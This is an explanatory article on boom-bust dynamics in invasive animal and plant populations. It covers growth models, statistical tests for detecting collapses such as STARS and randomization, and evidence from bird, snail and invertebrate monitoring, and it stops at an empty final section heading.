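# Boom, Bust and Persistence in Invasive Populations

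## What ecologists mean by a boom and a bust

An invasive species is an organism that people carry, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not live before, and that then spreads and does harm there. Some invasive populations climb to outbreak numbers and, within years or decades, fall to a small fraction of their peak, a pattern ecologists call a boom-bust. Others never decline for long. Seafarers took the Pacific rat to remote islands more than three thousand years ago, and according to Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, it is still there and has permanently altered those islands.

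The word "invasive" has two current meanings. Under European Union Regulation 1143/2014, an invasive alien species is one whose introduction or spread threatens or harms biodiversity. Haubrock and colleagues prefer to define the word by spread alone. Many species have never been assessed for harm, and where harm has been assessed, pollution, habitat destruction or a warming climate may account for part of it. Both meanings matter for boom-busts because an invader can stop spreading and still do damage.

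### From arrival to spread

In 1929 an entomologist named Myers sailed from Trinidad to Manila on a rice ship and listed every kind of animal aboard. He counted 41, most of them insects, and flour beetles crawled out of his clothes when he unpacked at his hotel. The British zoologist Charles Elton retold the story in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, a short 1958 book that has become the field's classic text.

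Many such stowaways never establish a lasting population. Founding populations are usually tiny, and Liebhold and Tobin (2008) point to two hazards of small numbers. One is chance, since a single storm can kill a dozen animals but leave a population of a thousand almost intact. The other is the Allee effect, in which a population's growth rate falls as its numbers fall, for instance because mates become harder to find.

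A population that survives this stage may still go through a long lag phase, the delay between introduction and the start of rapid increase or spread. The length of this phase varies enormously. *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island* gives a mean of 11.8 years for 35 non-native insects, and about 20 years for the gypsy moth to spread 500 metres from where it escaped in the United States. For woody plants in Europe, estimates run to 131 years for shrubs and 170 for trees. These plant estimates are uncertain because, as *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* explains, they compare the date when a species appears on planting lists with the date when it appears in a published flora, a catalogue of a region's plants. Several decades can pass between one flora and the next, so some of the apparent lag may be a delay in publication.

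A plant's lag may end when an animal or fungus it depends on arrives, or when generations of recombination have adapted it to the new place. Ecologists use the term sleeper population for an established population that stays scarce and can erupt when conditions change.

### Growth with and without a limit

The simplest description of a multiplying population is exponential growth:

dN/dt = rN

Here N is the number of individuals, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The symbol r stands for the intrinsic rate of increase: births minus deaths, per individual and per unit of time, when nothing holds the population back. Since every new individual adds to the breeding stock, the population doubles at a fixed interval of about 0.69/r. No environment can sustain that for long, so the logistic equation adds a brake:

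dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the population the environment can support indefinitely. The bracket is the share of that capacity still unused. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N equals K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. If N exceeds K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks.

K depends on the place as much as on the species. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish from the Atlantic, bypassed Niagara Falls through a ship canal and multiplied explosively in Lakes Huron and Michigan, where the American catch of lake trout fell from 8.6 million pounds to 26,000 in ten years. Lampreys never became numerous in Lake Erie. Elton attributed this to the scarcity of lake trout there and to streams unfit for spawning, both of which imply a low K.

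A short run shows what the brake does. Take ten founders, an r of 0.5 per year and a K of 10,000.

| Year | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 122 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,484 | 1,293 |
| 15 | 18,080 | 6,441 |
| 20 | 220,265 | 9,566 |
| 25 | 2,683,373 | 9,963 |

The two columns are nearly identical for the first five years. The logistic population grows fastest at half of K, just before year 14, when it adds 1,250 individuals a year. It takes more than nine years to reach 1,000 and fewer than nine to grow from 1,000 to 9,000. Someone monitoring it with a few traps would catch almost nothing for most of a decade and then see a sudden increase, although r and K never changed. The biologists Crooks and Soulé, whose definition appears in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, call this ordinary early part of the curve an inherent lag. In a prolonged lag,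 the population persists at low numbers for an extended period, which the logistic equation with a constant r does not produce.

The equation does not produce a bust either. The population rises towards K and stays there, so *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, by Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, uses logistic growth as the no-bust course in its simulations. Numbers collapse only if something happens that the equation leaves out. Deaths may rise because a disease arrives. The brake may act late, so that the population grows past K before it slows and then falls, which is called overshoot. K may also drop. If K falls to 1,000 in year 25 of the run above, the same equation takes the population from 9,963 to about 2,200 within one year and about 1,500 within two, after which it settles just above 1,000.

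### Four phases, and some look-alikes

That invented population goes through all four phases of what Strayer and colleagues call a solitary boom-bust. In the pre-boom phase, the species is absent or still in its lag. Its numbers rise rapidly in the boom and fall rapidly in the bust. In the post-bust phase, they stay well below the peak or drop to zero. The definition gives no figures for "rapidly" or "well below", and researchers who need them set their own.

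Burrowing worms of the genus *Marenzelleria* boomed and then declined in the Neva estuary, where the river that runs through St Petersburg meets the Baltic. Biologists first recorded them there in 1997. Their numbers changed little until 2009, when they surged after oxygen shortages had killed much of the native bottom fauna. For *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*, Golubkov and Golubkov (2024) sampled seven stations every August from 2014 to 2023 and found that the worms' average biomass fell nearly a hundredfold over that period. They suggest that changes in temperature, salinity and plankton, largely driven by climate, may be the cause. Numbers have been low at both deep and shallow stations only since 2021, so it is too early to know whether the worms are in a lasting post-bust phase or a temporary trough.

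A population can boom and bust more than once. In a recurrent boom-bust, the rise and fall repeat, sometimes with smaller and smaller peaks. If the peaks come at roughly regular intervals, the pattern is cyclic. Economists usually mean recurrent booms and busts, whereas invasion biologists have mostly studied solitary ones, probably because a single bust offers hope that an invaded place will recover by itself. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in a short record. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See Them, Now you don't!*, judged that several widely cited collapses of introduced species may be temporary lows in a more or less regular cycle. They add that such a cycle may be impossible on a small island, where a population may never recover after a crash and may die out.

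Seasonal changes also technically fit the definition. Midge populations, for example, boom every summer and bust every autumn. Strayer and colleagues follow custom in excluding such swings, and field researchers can keep them out of their data by sampling at the same time each year, as the Golubkovs did.

A spontaneous decline is one that deliberate control did not produce. Around 1929 a few African mosquitoes of the species *Anopheles gambiae* reached north-eastern Brazil, probably on a fast French destroyer from Dakar. They spread quietly along the coast for some years, then caused a malaria epidemic in 1938 and 1939 that killed some twenty thousand people, by the estimate in Elton's book. The Brazilian government and the Rockefeller Foundation then hired more than three thousand staff to treat the breeding pools and spray the houses, and within three years the species was gone from South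 America. A graph of this population would look like a textbook solitary boom-bust, including the lag, but the decline is not evidence of what the mosquito would have done if left alone, because people brought it about.

### Numbers, range and impact

So far, N has meant the number of individuals, or biomass as a proxy for it, but researchers do not always measure that. Strayer and colleagues could identify the measure used in 53 studies of boom-busts. Of these, 24 used the number of individuals per unit of area and 13 the total number, while others used biomass, catches or, in six cases, the size of the range. A population's numbers can grow well before its range does. The beetle *Merizodus soledadinus* arrived at Port-Couvreux, in the Kerguelen Islands of the southern Indian Ocean, in 1913. In 1939 an entomologist found it there at high density but found none in several other parts of the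 archipelago, so its numbers had boomed while its range was still in the lag phase.

It is also easy to mistake a levelling off in the number of countries a species occupies for stable abundance. *World Spread of Tropical Soda Apple (Solanum viarum) under Global Change* divides the history of a thorny South American weed into a lag before 1980, a spread from 1980 to 2010 and an equilibrium since, based on how many countries had it: nine in 1980, 36 in 2010 and 41 at the last count. Within any one of those countries, the weed could be increasing, decreasing or stable.

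Impact, the change that an invader causes in native species or ecosystems, is a third quantity and often the one people care about. Zebra mussels, small freshwater shellfish that filter plankton, invaded the Hudson River in New York State. Strayer and colleagues compared the density of the mussels there from 1993 to 2013 with the biomass of zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that the invasion had depleted. Variation in mussel density accounted for less than one per cent of the variation in zooplankton. The effect on zooplankton went through a boom and a bust while mussel density followed a different course, apparently because the body size of the mussels had shifted. In other invasions, harm may arrive years after the invader does, or outlast it. People will also not always agree that a given change is harmful. Two species of spinefoot, plant-eating fish that have turned Mediterranean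 algal forests into bare rock, rank first by catch and by value in Cyprus's commercial and recreational fisheries, according to Haubrock and colleagues.

The area under study matters as much as the quantity measured. A population can decline in one pond or field while growing across the region. Imagine a weed that reaches 1,000 plants in its first year at a site, falls to 100 in its second and stays there. If it colonises one new site in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, the region holds 1,000, then 2,100, then 4,300, then 8,700 plants. By the fourth year, every site older than a year has lost nine tenths of its weeds, and a botanist watching any one of them would report a bust. Yet the regional population has more than doubled every year. The regional total falls only when the weed runs out of new sites, dropping to 1,500 plants across the fifteen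 sites.

Many invasive plants flourish on freshly disturbed ground and give way as other vegetation closes over them, while new clearings open nearby. Each patch therefore goes through a boom and a bust, but the population across the whole landscape may not. For this reason, Strayer and colleagues regard boom-busts on plots of a few square metres as common and of little interest. They ask every study to state its spatial scale but do not prescribe one.

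### Where the idea came from, and what hangs on it

In his 1958 book, Elton wrote of "ecological explosions", enormous increases in the numbers of an organism that had escaped the forces holding it in check, and he remarked that they may also die down slowly. One of his examples was Canadian waterweed, which choked British rivers and canals in the mid-nineteenth century and then dwindled for reasons he called quite unknown. He did not take this as proof that nature puts itself right. In *Foreword to Chapter Six* of the book's second edition, Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) quote him from 1930: "The 'balance of nature' does not exist". They also note that the same waterweed is still highly invasive in New Zealand.

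The zoologist Mark Williamson described several boom-busts, mostly on islands, in *Biological Invasions* (1996). Outside ecology, the idea became more optimistic. In a 2013 Dutch survey, an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion, and the journalist Fred Pearce wrote in 2015 that most introduced species die out or "settle down and become model eco-citizens".

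If an invasive population is going to collapse anyway, the sensible course may be to do nothing, or at most to limit the damage until the collapse comes. Killing or removing an established invader costs money, often kills native animals as well, and may fail. But this argument holds only if the decline is likely in the species at hand, lasts, and covers the whole area that people want to protect, and if the harm falls along with the numbers. Simberloff and Gibbons accept the prospect of a collapse as a reason for inaction only for the few species in which observers have repeatedly seen spontaneous collapse, and they warn that even then the damage may persist.

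Ecologists disagree about how often harmful invaders collapse. Williamson thought boom-busts "not common", and Simberloff and Gibbons called spontaneous crashes "a minor phenomenon". But Mark Davis, in a 2009 textbook, described decline after a period of dominance as "a common dynamic", and Julie Lockwood and colleagues wrote in a 2013 textbook that boom-busts "may be quite common". Strayer and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to a shortage of long records and partly to loose definitions. For example, some researchers have reported a boom-bust after a population fell by little more than half, while Simberloff and Gibbons counted only falls of at least 90 per cent in under thirty years.

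## How to tell a bust from an ordinary fluctuation

Weather, food and chance differences in breeding success change the size of every wild population from year to year, and observers miss a different share of it in each count. Identifying a bust therefore requires a rule for how deep, fast and lasting a decline must be, and a way to apply that rule to inconsistent counts.

### Criteria in use

Simberloff and Gibbons's criterion is a fall of at least 90 per cent in under thirty years, with no minimum time for numbers to stay low. In a 2016 study of non-native birds, Aagaard and Lockwood shortened the period to ten years and added that the population must stay collapsed for at least three years. The Neva worms from the last section declined far enough and fast enough for either rule, but their three summers of scarcity only just meet Aagaard and Lockwood's minimum.

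Explicit rules like these are unusual. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 published studies of boom-busts and found that 23 supported the claim with a narrative account and three gave no criterion. Of the 29 that quantified the fall, 13 reported a fall of less than 90 per cent, and nine of those reported less than 75. The data covered ten years or less in 22 of the 54 studies whose length the reviewers could establish, which is barely enough time to record a boom, a fall and enough of the aftermath to show whether the fall lasted.

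Strayer and colleagues nevertheless decline to set a single threshold. A threshold could depend on how rare such a fall is among populations in general, how large it is compared with the population's usual fluctuations, or whether it takes the invader below the density at which it does damage. Each basis is defensible, but they may give different answers. Species also differ in how fast their populations turn over. If an invasive tree stopped regenerating and lost 1 per cent of its adults a year, its population would take 229 years to fall by 90 per cent. Neither rule would ever count this as a collapse, though the population was bound to die out from the first year. Counting in generations instead of years helps, but not when measuring range or impact, which may change on a different time scale. A fall of 20 per cent may also matter a great deal in one place and not at all in another, and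 a decline that met a universal threshold would be easy to detect in some data sets and impossible to detect in others.

They instead ask researchers to choose a specific criterion deliberately for each study, rather than fit one afterwards to a data set picked because it showed a decline. A zooplankton researcher might define a bust as a fall below a stated number of animals per litre within a stated number of years, and a forester might use a percentage of standing biomass.

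### Why the fall from peak to trough misleads

Most ecologists who measure a bust calculate the percentage fall from the highest count to the lowest count after it. For annual counts of 100, 130, 90, 70 and 110, this method gives a fall of 46 per cent, from 130 to 70, even though the average is 100, the last count is higher than the first, and nothing suggests a trend.

Measuring a decline from the highest count in a series to the lowest can make ordinary variation look like a bust. The highest count is likely to come from a good year in which the counters also happened to find a larger share of the population than usual, and the lowest from a bad year in which they found a smaller share. If a population stays level at 100 and the counts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 30, thirty years of counts will typically range from about 40 to about 160. If the high comes before the low,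 the population will appear to have fallen by about three quarters.

Strayer and colleagues tested the measure on simulated populations whose true course they knew. In the standard case, the population grew, lost 50 per cent of its numbers in a bust beginning in year 10, and was tracked until 30 years after the peak. They added random error to the counts, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the mean, and smoothed them with three-year running averages. They then varied the depth of the bust, the error (10, 30 or 100 per cent), the length of the record and the method of calculating the fall. The measure tended to exaggerate the bust, sometimes badly, and frequently indicated busts in populations that had grown to carrying capacity and stayed there. Steadier counts, deeper real falls and smoothing reduced the bias. They also report less bias in longer records, though one might expect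 more for a population that merely fluctuates, since each added year is another chance of an extreme count.

They conclude that some published boom-busts are probably exaggerated or entirely spurious, but their simulations cannot show which ones. Noise of ordinary size is unlikely to produce a fall of 99 per cent in careful counts, so the studies that reported falls of a half or two thirds are the most open to doubt.

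### Comparing averages

A fairer measure uses all the counts. Take a series of n counts that begins once the first growth is over, and split it into the last k counts and the n − k before them. Strayer and colleagues define

B_k = (early mean − late mean) / early mean

B_k is 0 if the average has not changed, 1 if the population has died out, and negative if it has grown. For example, the series 90, 110, 100, 95, 105, 40, 60, 50 falls by 64 per cent from its peak of 110 to its trough of 40. With k = 3, the mean of the first three values is 100 and the mean of the last three is 50, so B_3 is 0.5, a fall of 50 per cent. The peak-to-trough figure is 14 percentage points higher because it compares an unusually good year with an unusually bad one.

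To judge whether such a drop could be due to chance, a researcher shuffles the counts into random order many times, calculates B_k for each shuffle, and sees how often it is at least as large as the real one. With eight counts, the researcher can calculate the probability exactly. There are 56 ways to choose which three counts come last, and only the actual choice gives a drop as large as 50 per cent, so the probability is under 2 per cent. For the five trendless counts with k = 2, B_2 is 0.16, and three of the ten possible pairs give a drop at least as large, so the probability is 30 per cent, which is too high to call the drop a bust.

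This randomization test needs little data and no theory of how the population grows, but its result depends on the choice of starting year. If the first count is dropped from the trendless series, the series begins at its peak of 130 and the other three counts average 90. B_3 is then 0.31, so a population with no trend appears to have lost nearly a third of its animals. Shuffling also treats the years as interchangeable, but each year's animals are the survivors and offspring of the previous year's, so low years tend to come in runs even without a bust. When Strayer and colleagues proposed the test in 2017, nobody had checked how reliably it detects real busts.

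### Regime-shift detection

Climate scientists have long had a similar problem in detecting regime shifts, which are abrupt changes from one lasting average level to another. Ecologists have borrowed their methods. *A sequential algorithm for testing climate regime shifts* (Rodionov, 2004) introduced a common one, STARS, which works through a record one year at a time, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand when a shift occurred.

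The researcher first chooses a cut-off length, l, roughly the shortest regime of interest, and a significance level, the risk of a false alarm that the test will accept. These fix the smallest difference between two averages that will count:

diff = t √(2σ²/l)

Here σ² is the variance of the counts, averaged over every run of l consecutive years, and t is a multiplier from standard statistical tables that increases as the accepted risk decreases. The level of the first regime is the mean of the first l counts. If a new count lies within diff of the current level, the regime continues, and its level becomes the mean of the latest l counts. If the count lies further away, that year becomes the possible start of a new regime.

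The algorithm then uses the counts from the following years to test the candidate shift. For a fall, it keeps a running total of how far each count lies below the trigger level (the old mean minus diff), subtracting the difference when a count lies above it. This total divided by lσ is the regime shift index. If the index turns negative within l years, the algorithm drops the candidate and resumes testing from the next year. If the index stays positive throughout, the algorithm accepts the shift and uses the mean of the new regime for later comparisons.

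The eight-count series illustrates this with a cut-off of three years, which is shorter than a real study would use but keeps the arithmetic short. The average variance is 436 and t at the 5 per cent level is 2.776, so diff is 47.3. The counts in years 4 and 5 do not trigger the test. By year 5 the regime mean is 100, so the trigger level is 52.7, and the count of 40 in year 6 triggers the test.

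| Year | Count | Amount below 52.7 | Running total | Regime shift index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 60 | −7.3 | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 50 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.13 |

The index stays positive, so the test finds a shift in year 6 and confirms it in year 8. In a record this short, one count can change the result. If the count in year 7 had been 70 instead of 60, the index would have turned negative and the test would have found no bust, although B_3 would still have been 0.47.

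Strayer and colleagues tested a later version of the method on their simulated populations, using a ten-year cut-off and 100 runs for each case. It usually found one shift around year 6, when growth levelled off, and another around year 14 or 15, several years after the bust began. It missed more busts when they were shallow, the counts were noisy or the record was short. But it raised few false alarms in populations that had not declined, where the peak-to-trough measure performs worst.

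Haines, Planque and Buttay seriously challenge that favourable result in *Poor performance of regime shift detection methods in marine ecosystems*. They ran STARS and three other methods on 32 annual series from the Norwegian Sea, from water conditions up to fish stocks, and on simulated controls that contained no shift. All four methods had high to very high false-positive rates. The disagreement is most likely due to red noise, in which each value depends partly on the one before, so that highs and lows cluster and look like regimes. Rodionov warned from the start that STARS, his method, cannot tell true regimes from red noise. This limitation matters for population records because animal populations carry over from year to year, so a step that STARS finds in one needs support from other evidence.

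Later versions of the program include a correction. The help page for *Sequential Regime Shift Detection Software*, hosted by NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, explains how to estimate the carry-over between years and filter it out before testing. It also says that the estimate is hard to get when a series contains both red noise and real shifts.

The settings also affect the result. In Rodionov's own example, which uses a century of a North Pacific sea temperature index, a cut-off of ten years produced a shift in 1958 but none for the return, which was too gradual. With a cut-off of seven years or fewer, the return appeared in 1962, and with fifteen or more, the 1958 shift no longer appeared. NOAA shows that giving less weight to one exceptional winter, 1917, moves a shift in English winter temperatures from 1920 to 1911. The dates are therefore approximate. Conversi and Marini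 (2019), in *Detection of regime shifts in the environment*, added shifts to synthetic data and found that STARS usually placed them a few time units early, whereas in the simulations of Strayer and colleagues it placed the bust late.

Once the steps are found, someone still has to decide which sequences of them count as a boom-bust. In *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, Oro and Tirabassi (2026) applied STARS, with a six-year cut-off, to forty years of counts of native waterbirds recolonising wetlands in the Valencia region of Spain. Their broad definition counted any series with a high regime between two lower ones as a boom-bust. Only 17 per cent of those cases met their strict definition, which required a peak regime averaging more than 50 breeding pairs a year, a baseline below ten, and a final regime below half the peak. They also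 had to leave out 538 of their 640 series, because when a species appears for a year and then disappears, the algorithm returns either a string of spurious regimes or one flat line.

### Other tests

Aagaard and colleagues devised a Bayesian method for records with many zeros, where a count of zero may mean only that nobody saw the animal. The method generates a very large number of possible population histories consistent with the counts and their uncertainty. It then takes the share of histories that meet a stated criterion, such as a fall of 90 per cent within ten years, as the probability of a collapse. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this probability reflects the uncertainty in the counts. It still depends on the criterion, and a criterion that starts from the highest value in each history may keep some of the bias of the peak-to-trough measure. Strayer and colleagues expect the method to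 be more useful for rare native species than for invaders.

Researchers can also fit a logistic curve to the counts with and without an added drop, and test whether the drop improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. This would suit a new invader in principle, but estimating so many parameters takes a long record, and Strayer and colleagues knew of no ecologist who had used the method to detect a bust. Economists have similar methods for detecting property bubbles, but these typically need thousands of data points. For some pests, the only data are the dates of outbreaks. A researcher can then use the time since the last outbreak to estimate the probability that outbreaks have stopped, as conservationists do with sightings of a species that may be extinct.

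### What a short record hides

No test can make up for missing years of data. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have trapped ladybirds on yellow sticky cards every growing season in annual crops, perennial crops and forest. Bahlai and Landis (2026) analysed the catches from 1993 to 2023 in *Asynchronous declines of native and exotic insect predators reduce pest suppression potential*. The combined catch of the four exotic ladybird species peaked in 2005, fell until about 2018, and then rose again through 2023.

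A study that ended in 2018 would have shown a boom and a long decline, while one that began in 2016 would have shown an increase of 40 per cent. A straight line fitted to all 31 years falls by 23 per cent, which doesn't meet anyone's criterion for a bust. Bahlai and Landis describe 2023 as a second peak, but it is the last year of the record, so nobody can tell from these data whether a fall followed. The seven-spotted ladybird, the most abundant species at the site, was already at a peak when the record began in 1993, so any boom that led to that peak is missing from the data.

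The researchers could not have known at the time that the trends they saw in the native species would not last. From 1993 to 2000 the native catch appeared to grow by 57 per cent a year, largely because of one good year, 1998. An earlier study from the same site, with data to 2015, found that the natives had declined and then stabilised, but between 2016 and 2023 they fell by 63 per cent. The swings were strongest in traps hung in annual crops, and the forest plots showed no significant ones.

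Even with a good record, it takes years to confirm a bust. Aagaard and Lockwood's rule needs three years of low numbers after the fall, and STARS with a ten-year cut-off needs nine more years of counts after the first low one to complete its index. A partial index can give an earlier hint. In Rodionov's sea-temperature series, 32 of the 94 years looked at first like the start of a new regime, about as many as in random numbers. Only six held up over ten years of testing, and they were the only ones whose index had reached 0.2 by the third year. That threshold comes from a single climate series, so there is no reason to expect it to apply to mussels or weeds.

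Strayer and colleagues suggest looking for the cause of a decline instead of waiting until they can confirm the decline from counts. To see whether predation is growing, ecologists could use cages to protect some of the invaders from predators and repeat the experiment every few years. They could also measure whether the food that limits the population is running out.

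## How often invasive populations bust

Researchers disagree about how often invasive populations bust. Williamson called busts "not common", and Simberloff and Gibbons called them a "minor phenomenon", but textbooks by Davis and by Lockwood and her colleagues describe them as common or possibly common. Williamson's own book nevertheless discusses collapses in more than thirty introduced species. In 2016, Aagaard and Lockwood wrote that severe, rapid and persistent declines "may be common among exotic populations". Golubkov and Golubkov describe boom and bust as the generally accepted course of an invasion but note numerous exceptions. One is the crustacean *Cercopagis pengoi*, which has stayed abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s.

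These phrases don't give a rate, because they have no denominator. Thirty collapses would be common among a hundred outbreaks but rare among ten thousand. The denominator could be all introductions, all populations that establish themselves, all that reach outbreak numbers, or all that someone counted for long enough. A manager facing an outbreak wants to know what share of outbreaks collapse, which almost no study has measured directly.

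### Collections of collapses

Simberloff and Gibbons collected reported collapses that met their 90 per cent criterion and examined their causes. Some may have been low points in a cycle, and competitors introduced later had probably caused several others that looked spontaneous. The few species that appear to collapse spontaneously and repeatedly include the giant African snail, *Achatina fulica*, and the Canadian waterweed that Elton described.

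Checking cases this way can show that a reported bust was something else, but not how many invaders never collapsed, because few people write a paper to report that a population is still there. "Minor" is therefore an informed judgement based on the collected cases, and Simberloff and Gibbons themselves complained that reliable long-term data were scarce.

The 56 papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed have the same gap, because they all study boom-busts. Sixteen of them (29 per cent) demonstrated a cause for the bust, 35 offered only a hypothesis, and five gave no cause. When authors proposed deliberate control by people as the cause, they were more likely to have demonstrated it than when they proposed any other mechanism. Many of the best-explained busts are therefore not evidence of spontaneous decline, and in the 40 papers without a demonstrated cause, nobody can be sure whether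 the decline was spontaneous.

### Sixty-eight populations of exotic birds

Aagaard and Lockwood came closer to measuring how often populations collapse, because they chose places first and looked for collapses afterwards. They used Audubon Society Christmas Bird Count records for 68 populations of exotic birds in Hawaii, Los Angeles, Miami and Cabo Rojo in Puerto Rico, where many of the exotic species come from escaped cage birds. On one day each winter, birdwatchers in the count record every bird they find within a fixed circle 15 miles across. Dividing the counts by the hours each party spent searching adjusts for differences in effort.

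They excluded populations that had not declined, that people hunted or controlled, that had less than ten years of records, or that were not clearly self-sustaining, which left 44. Of these, 35 had fallen by at least 90 per cent at some point, 24 had done so in under ten years, and 16 had then stayed that low for three years or more, which met their definition of a collapse. The 16 populations took 3.8 years on average to collapse and stayed collapsed for an average of 7.1 years (range 3 to 26). Four later recovered, and the other 12 were still scarce or had disappeared when the records ended.

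The bust rate is 16 of all 68 populations, or 24 per cent, if the 24 excluded populations are counted, and 16 of 44, or 36 per cent, if they are not. The right figure lies somewhere between, because some of the excluded populations may have been unsuitable for the test rather than stable or growing.

There are also reasons to think that 16 is too many. One of the 16, the red-whiskered bulbul in Hawaii, had only a 15 or 16 per cent probability of having collapsed, according to their computer model. The model's declines are measured from the highest value in each simulated history, which tends to exaggerate them. The bird count covers a single day, and in Los Angeles and Miami the count circle probably includes only part of a larger population, so birds that moved a few miles could be mistaken for birds that died.

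More important for the boom-bust question, the definition of collapse doesn't require a boom. In Hawaii, the common myna reached 135 birds per party-hour before it collapsed, but the yellow-faced grassquit also counts as a collapse, though it never exceeded 0.06, or about one bird for every 17 hours of searching. The disappearance of a bird that was always rare is weak evidence of what happens to outbreaks.

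Seven of the species had populations in more than one of the four places. House sparrows, spotted doves and rock pigeons did not collapse in any of them. Two finches, the nutmeg mannikin and the orange-cheeked waxbill, collapsed in both Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Two other finches collapsed in one place but not in another. Aagaard and Lockwood concluded that a species with several populations rarely collapses in all of them, and two of these seven did. But five of the seven had the same outcome everywhere they lived, which gives some support to Simberloff and Gibbons's view that a species' record elsewhere is worth consulting.

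### Trends in European monitoring data

Long-running monitoring programmes offer a less selective sample because they were not set up to follow crashes. *Long-term trends in abundances of non-native species* (Haubrock, Pilotto and colleagues, 2023) analysed 180 European time series from the sea, fresh water and land, with a median of 15 sampling years. At least one non-native species appeared in 150 of them. Local trends varied greatly, and the study found evidence of decline at marine and freshwater sites, mostly among fish, birds and invertebrates, even though reports of non-native species have increased rapidly since the late 1970s.

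These results suggest that decline is common, but they don't measure how often populations bust. A population that shrinks by 2 per cent a year has a clear downward trend but loses only about a quarter of its numbers in 15 years, while one that booms and busts within the record may have no overall trend.

In *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) analysed 165 time series covering 20 non-native invertebrates in European rivers and streams. Abundance trends differed markedly within species as well as between them, so whether a species such as the zebra mussel busts may depend on the population. The study included a species only if it was present for at least five consecutive sampled years, which leaves out any population that boomed and vanished faster than that.

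### Do the mud snails bust?

The New Zealand mud snail reached Britain by ship in 1859 and now lives in almost all of Europe. It reproduces without mating, and an adult in an invaded area produces about 230 young a year. Haubrock, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Invasion impacts and dynamics of a European-wide introduced species*, assembled records from 306 sites in twelve countries, more than half of them in Spain and Denmark. They found that 59 per cent of the populations went through first occurrence, exponential growth and then long-term saturation, a pattern they describe as consistent with boom-bust dynamics.

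At first sight it is the opposite. Saturation in the logistic equation means a population that has reached carrying capacity and stays there. In the usual "invasion curve", which plots the share of available land an invader occupies, saturation means that it is nearly everywhere. But the snail curve plots cumulative abundance, the running total of every year's count, as a stand-in for accumulated harm. A running total can only level off if the yearly counts become very small. Two invented populations show the difference:

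| Year | Count, with a bust | Running total | Count, no bust | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 260 | 200 | 260 |
| 4 | 100 | 360 | 200 | 460 |
| 5 | 30 | 390 | 200 | 660 |
| 6 | 10 | 400 | 200 | 860 |
| 7 | 5 | 405 | 200 | 1,060 |

The cumulative total for the population that busts flattens at about 400, while the total for the steady population keeps growing by 200 a year indefinitely. A truly flat cumulative curve therefore implies a severe bust.

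Whether 59 per cent of the snail populations really busted is less certain. The records span 17 years on average and contain only eight or nine years of sampling, while Haubrock and colleagues estimate that impact peaked about two decades after first detection. At many sites, the fitted curve may therefore level off partly beyond the sampled period. Also, if abundance fell by half, the running total would keep rising, only more slowly, and with so few points this is hard to distinguish from a plateau. Abundance across the 306 sites generally increased over time, which is possible if many snail populations busted but would be surprising if most had done so deeply and early. The 59 per cent is best read as the share of sites where growth slowed or reversed enough for the running total to fit an S-shaped curve. It does not measure how far numbers fell, so it cannot be compared with a 90 per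 cent criterion.

### Native birds that boom and bust

The highest figure comes from a study of returning birds rather than invaders. Oro and Tirabassi followed 47 waterbird species as they returned to 53 wetlands on Spain's Mediterranean coast, with most of the species within their historical range. Hunting, drainage and pollution had left the wetlands with few birds until legal protection began in the late 1980s. Of the 640 combinations of species and wetland, 102 had enough breeding birds to analyse. Of these 102 populations, 62 per cent went through a single boom and bust, 15 per cent went through several, 15 per cent rose throughout and 7 per cent declined throughout.

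The total of 77 per cent depends on a generous definition, which counts any high period between two lower ones. Suppose a species starts out scarce, as a returning bird must, and its numbers then pass through three higher levels in random order. Only one of the six possible orders rises all the way. The other five contain a high level with a lower one on each side, so 83 per cent of such histories would meet the definition by chance alone. Real waterbird numbers are not random, but the comparison shows how easily a series can meet the definition. Only 13 of the 102 series met the strict version.

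Even so, the native birds matter for explaining busts. Several popular explanations apply mainly to newcomers. An invader may arrive without its natural enemies and meet them later, or it may exploit native prey that take time to learn to avoid it. These explanations apply much less, if at all, to birds returning to their old breeding range. If those birds boom and bust anyway, then a boom and bust in an invader is not evidence that either process was involved. An ecologist who wants to credit an invader-specific cause has to show it directly, or show that invaders bust more often than comparable natives do.

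Only one like-for-like comparison of native and exotic populations is available, and it is small. Aagaard and colleagues applied the same method to 12 declining populations of native Hawaiian birds and found that three (25 per cent) had collapsed, compared with 10 of 28 declining exotic populations there (36 per cent). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the comparison gives no reason to think that exotic birds in Hawaii collapse more often than native ones, though samples this small could miss a real difference.

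Oro and Tirabassi go further and conclude that boom-busts can arise through intrinsic ecological processes alone, but their own results make that hard to accept in full. In three of the wetlands, rises and falls in different species were clearly synchronised, which points to an external cause, though rainfall did not explain it. Hunting continues in the area, and the ducks and coots most exposed to it have declined most. Conditions were changing for these birds, as they do for an invader that people start to trap. The study does establish that boom-busts can occur without any exotic trait.

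Oro and Tirabassi's study also deals with birds at single sites. They checked whether losses at one wetland matched gains at the others and found almost no sign of it, except in the slender-billed gull, which seems to alternate between two lagoons 20 kilometres apart. Some of the busts may still be birds leaving for wetlands outside the study area.

### What the samples leave out

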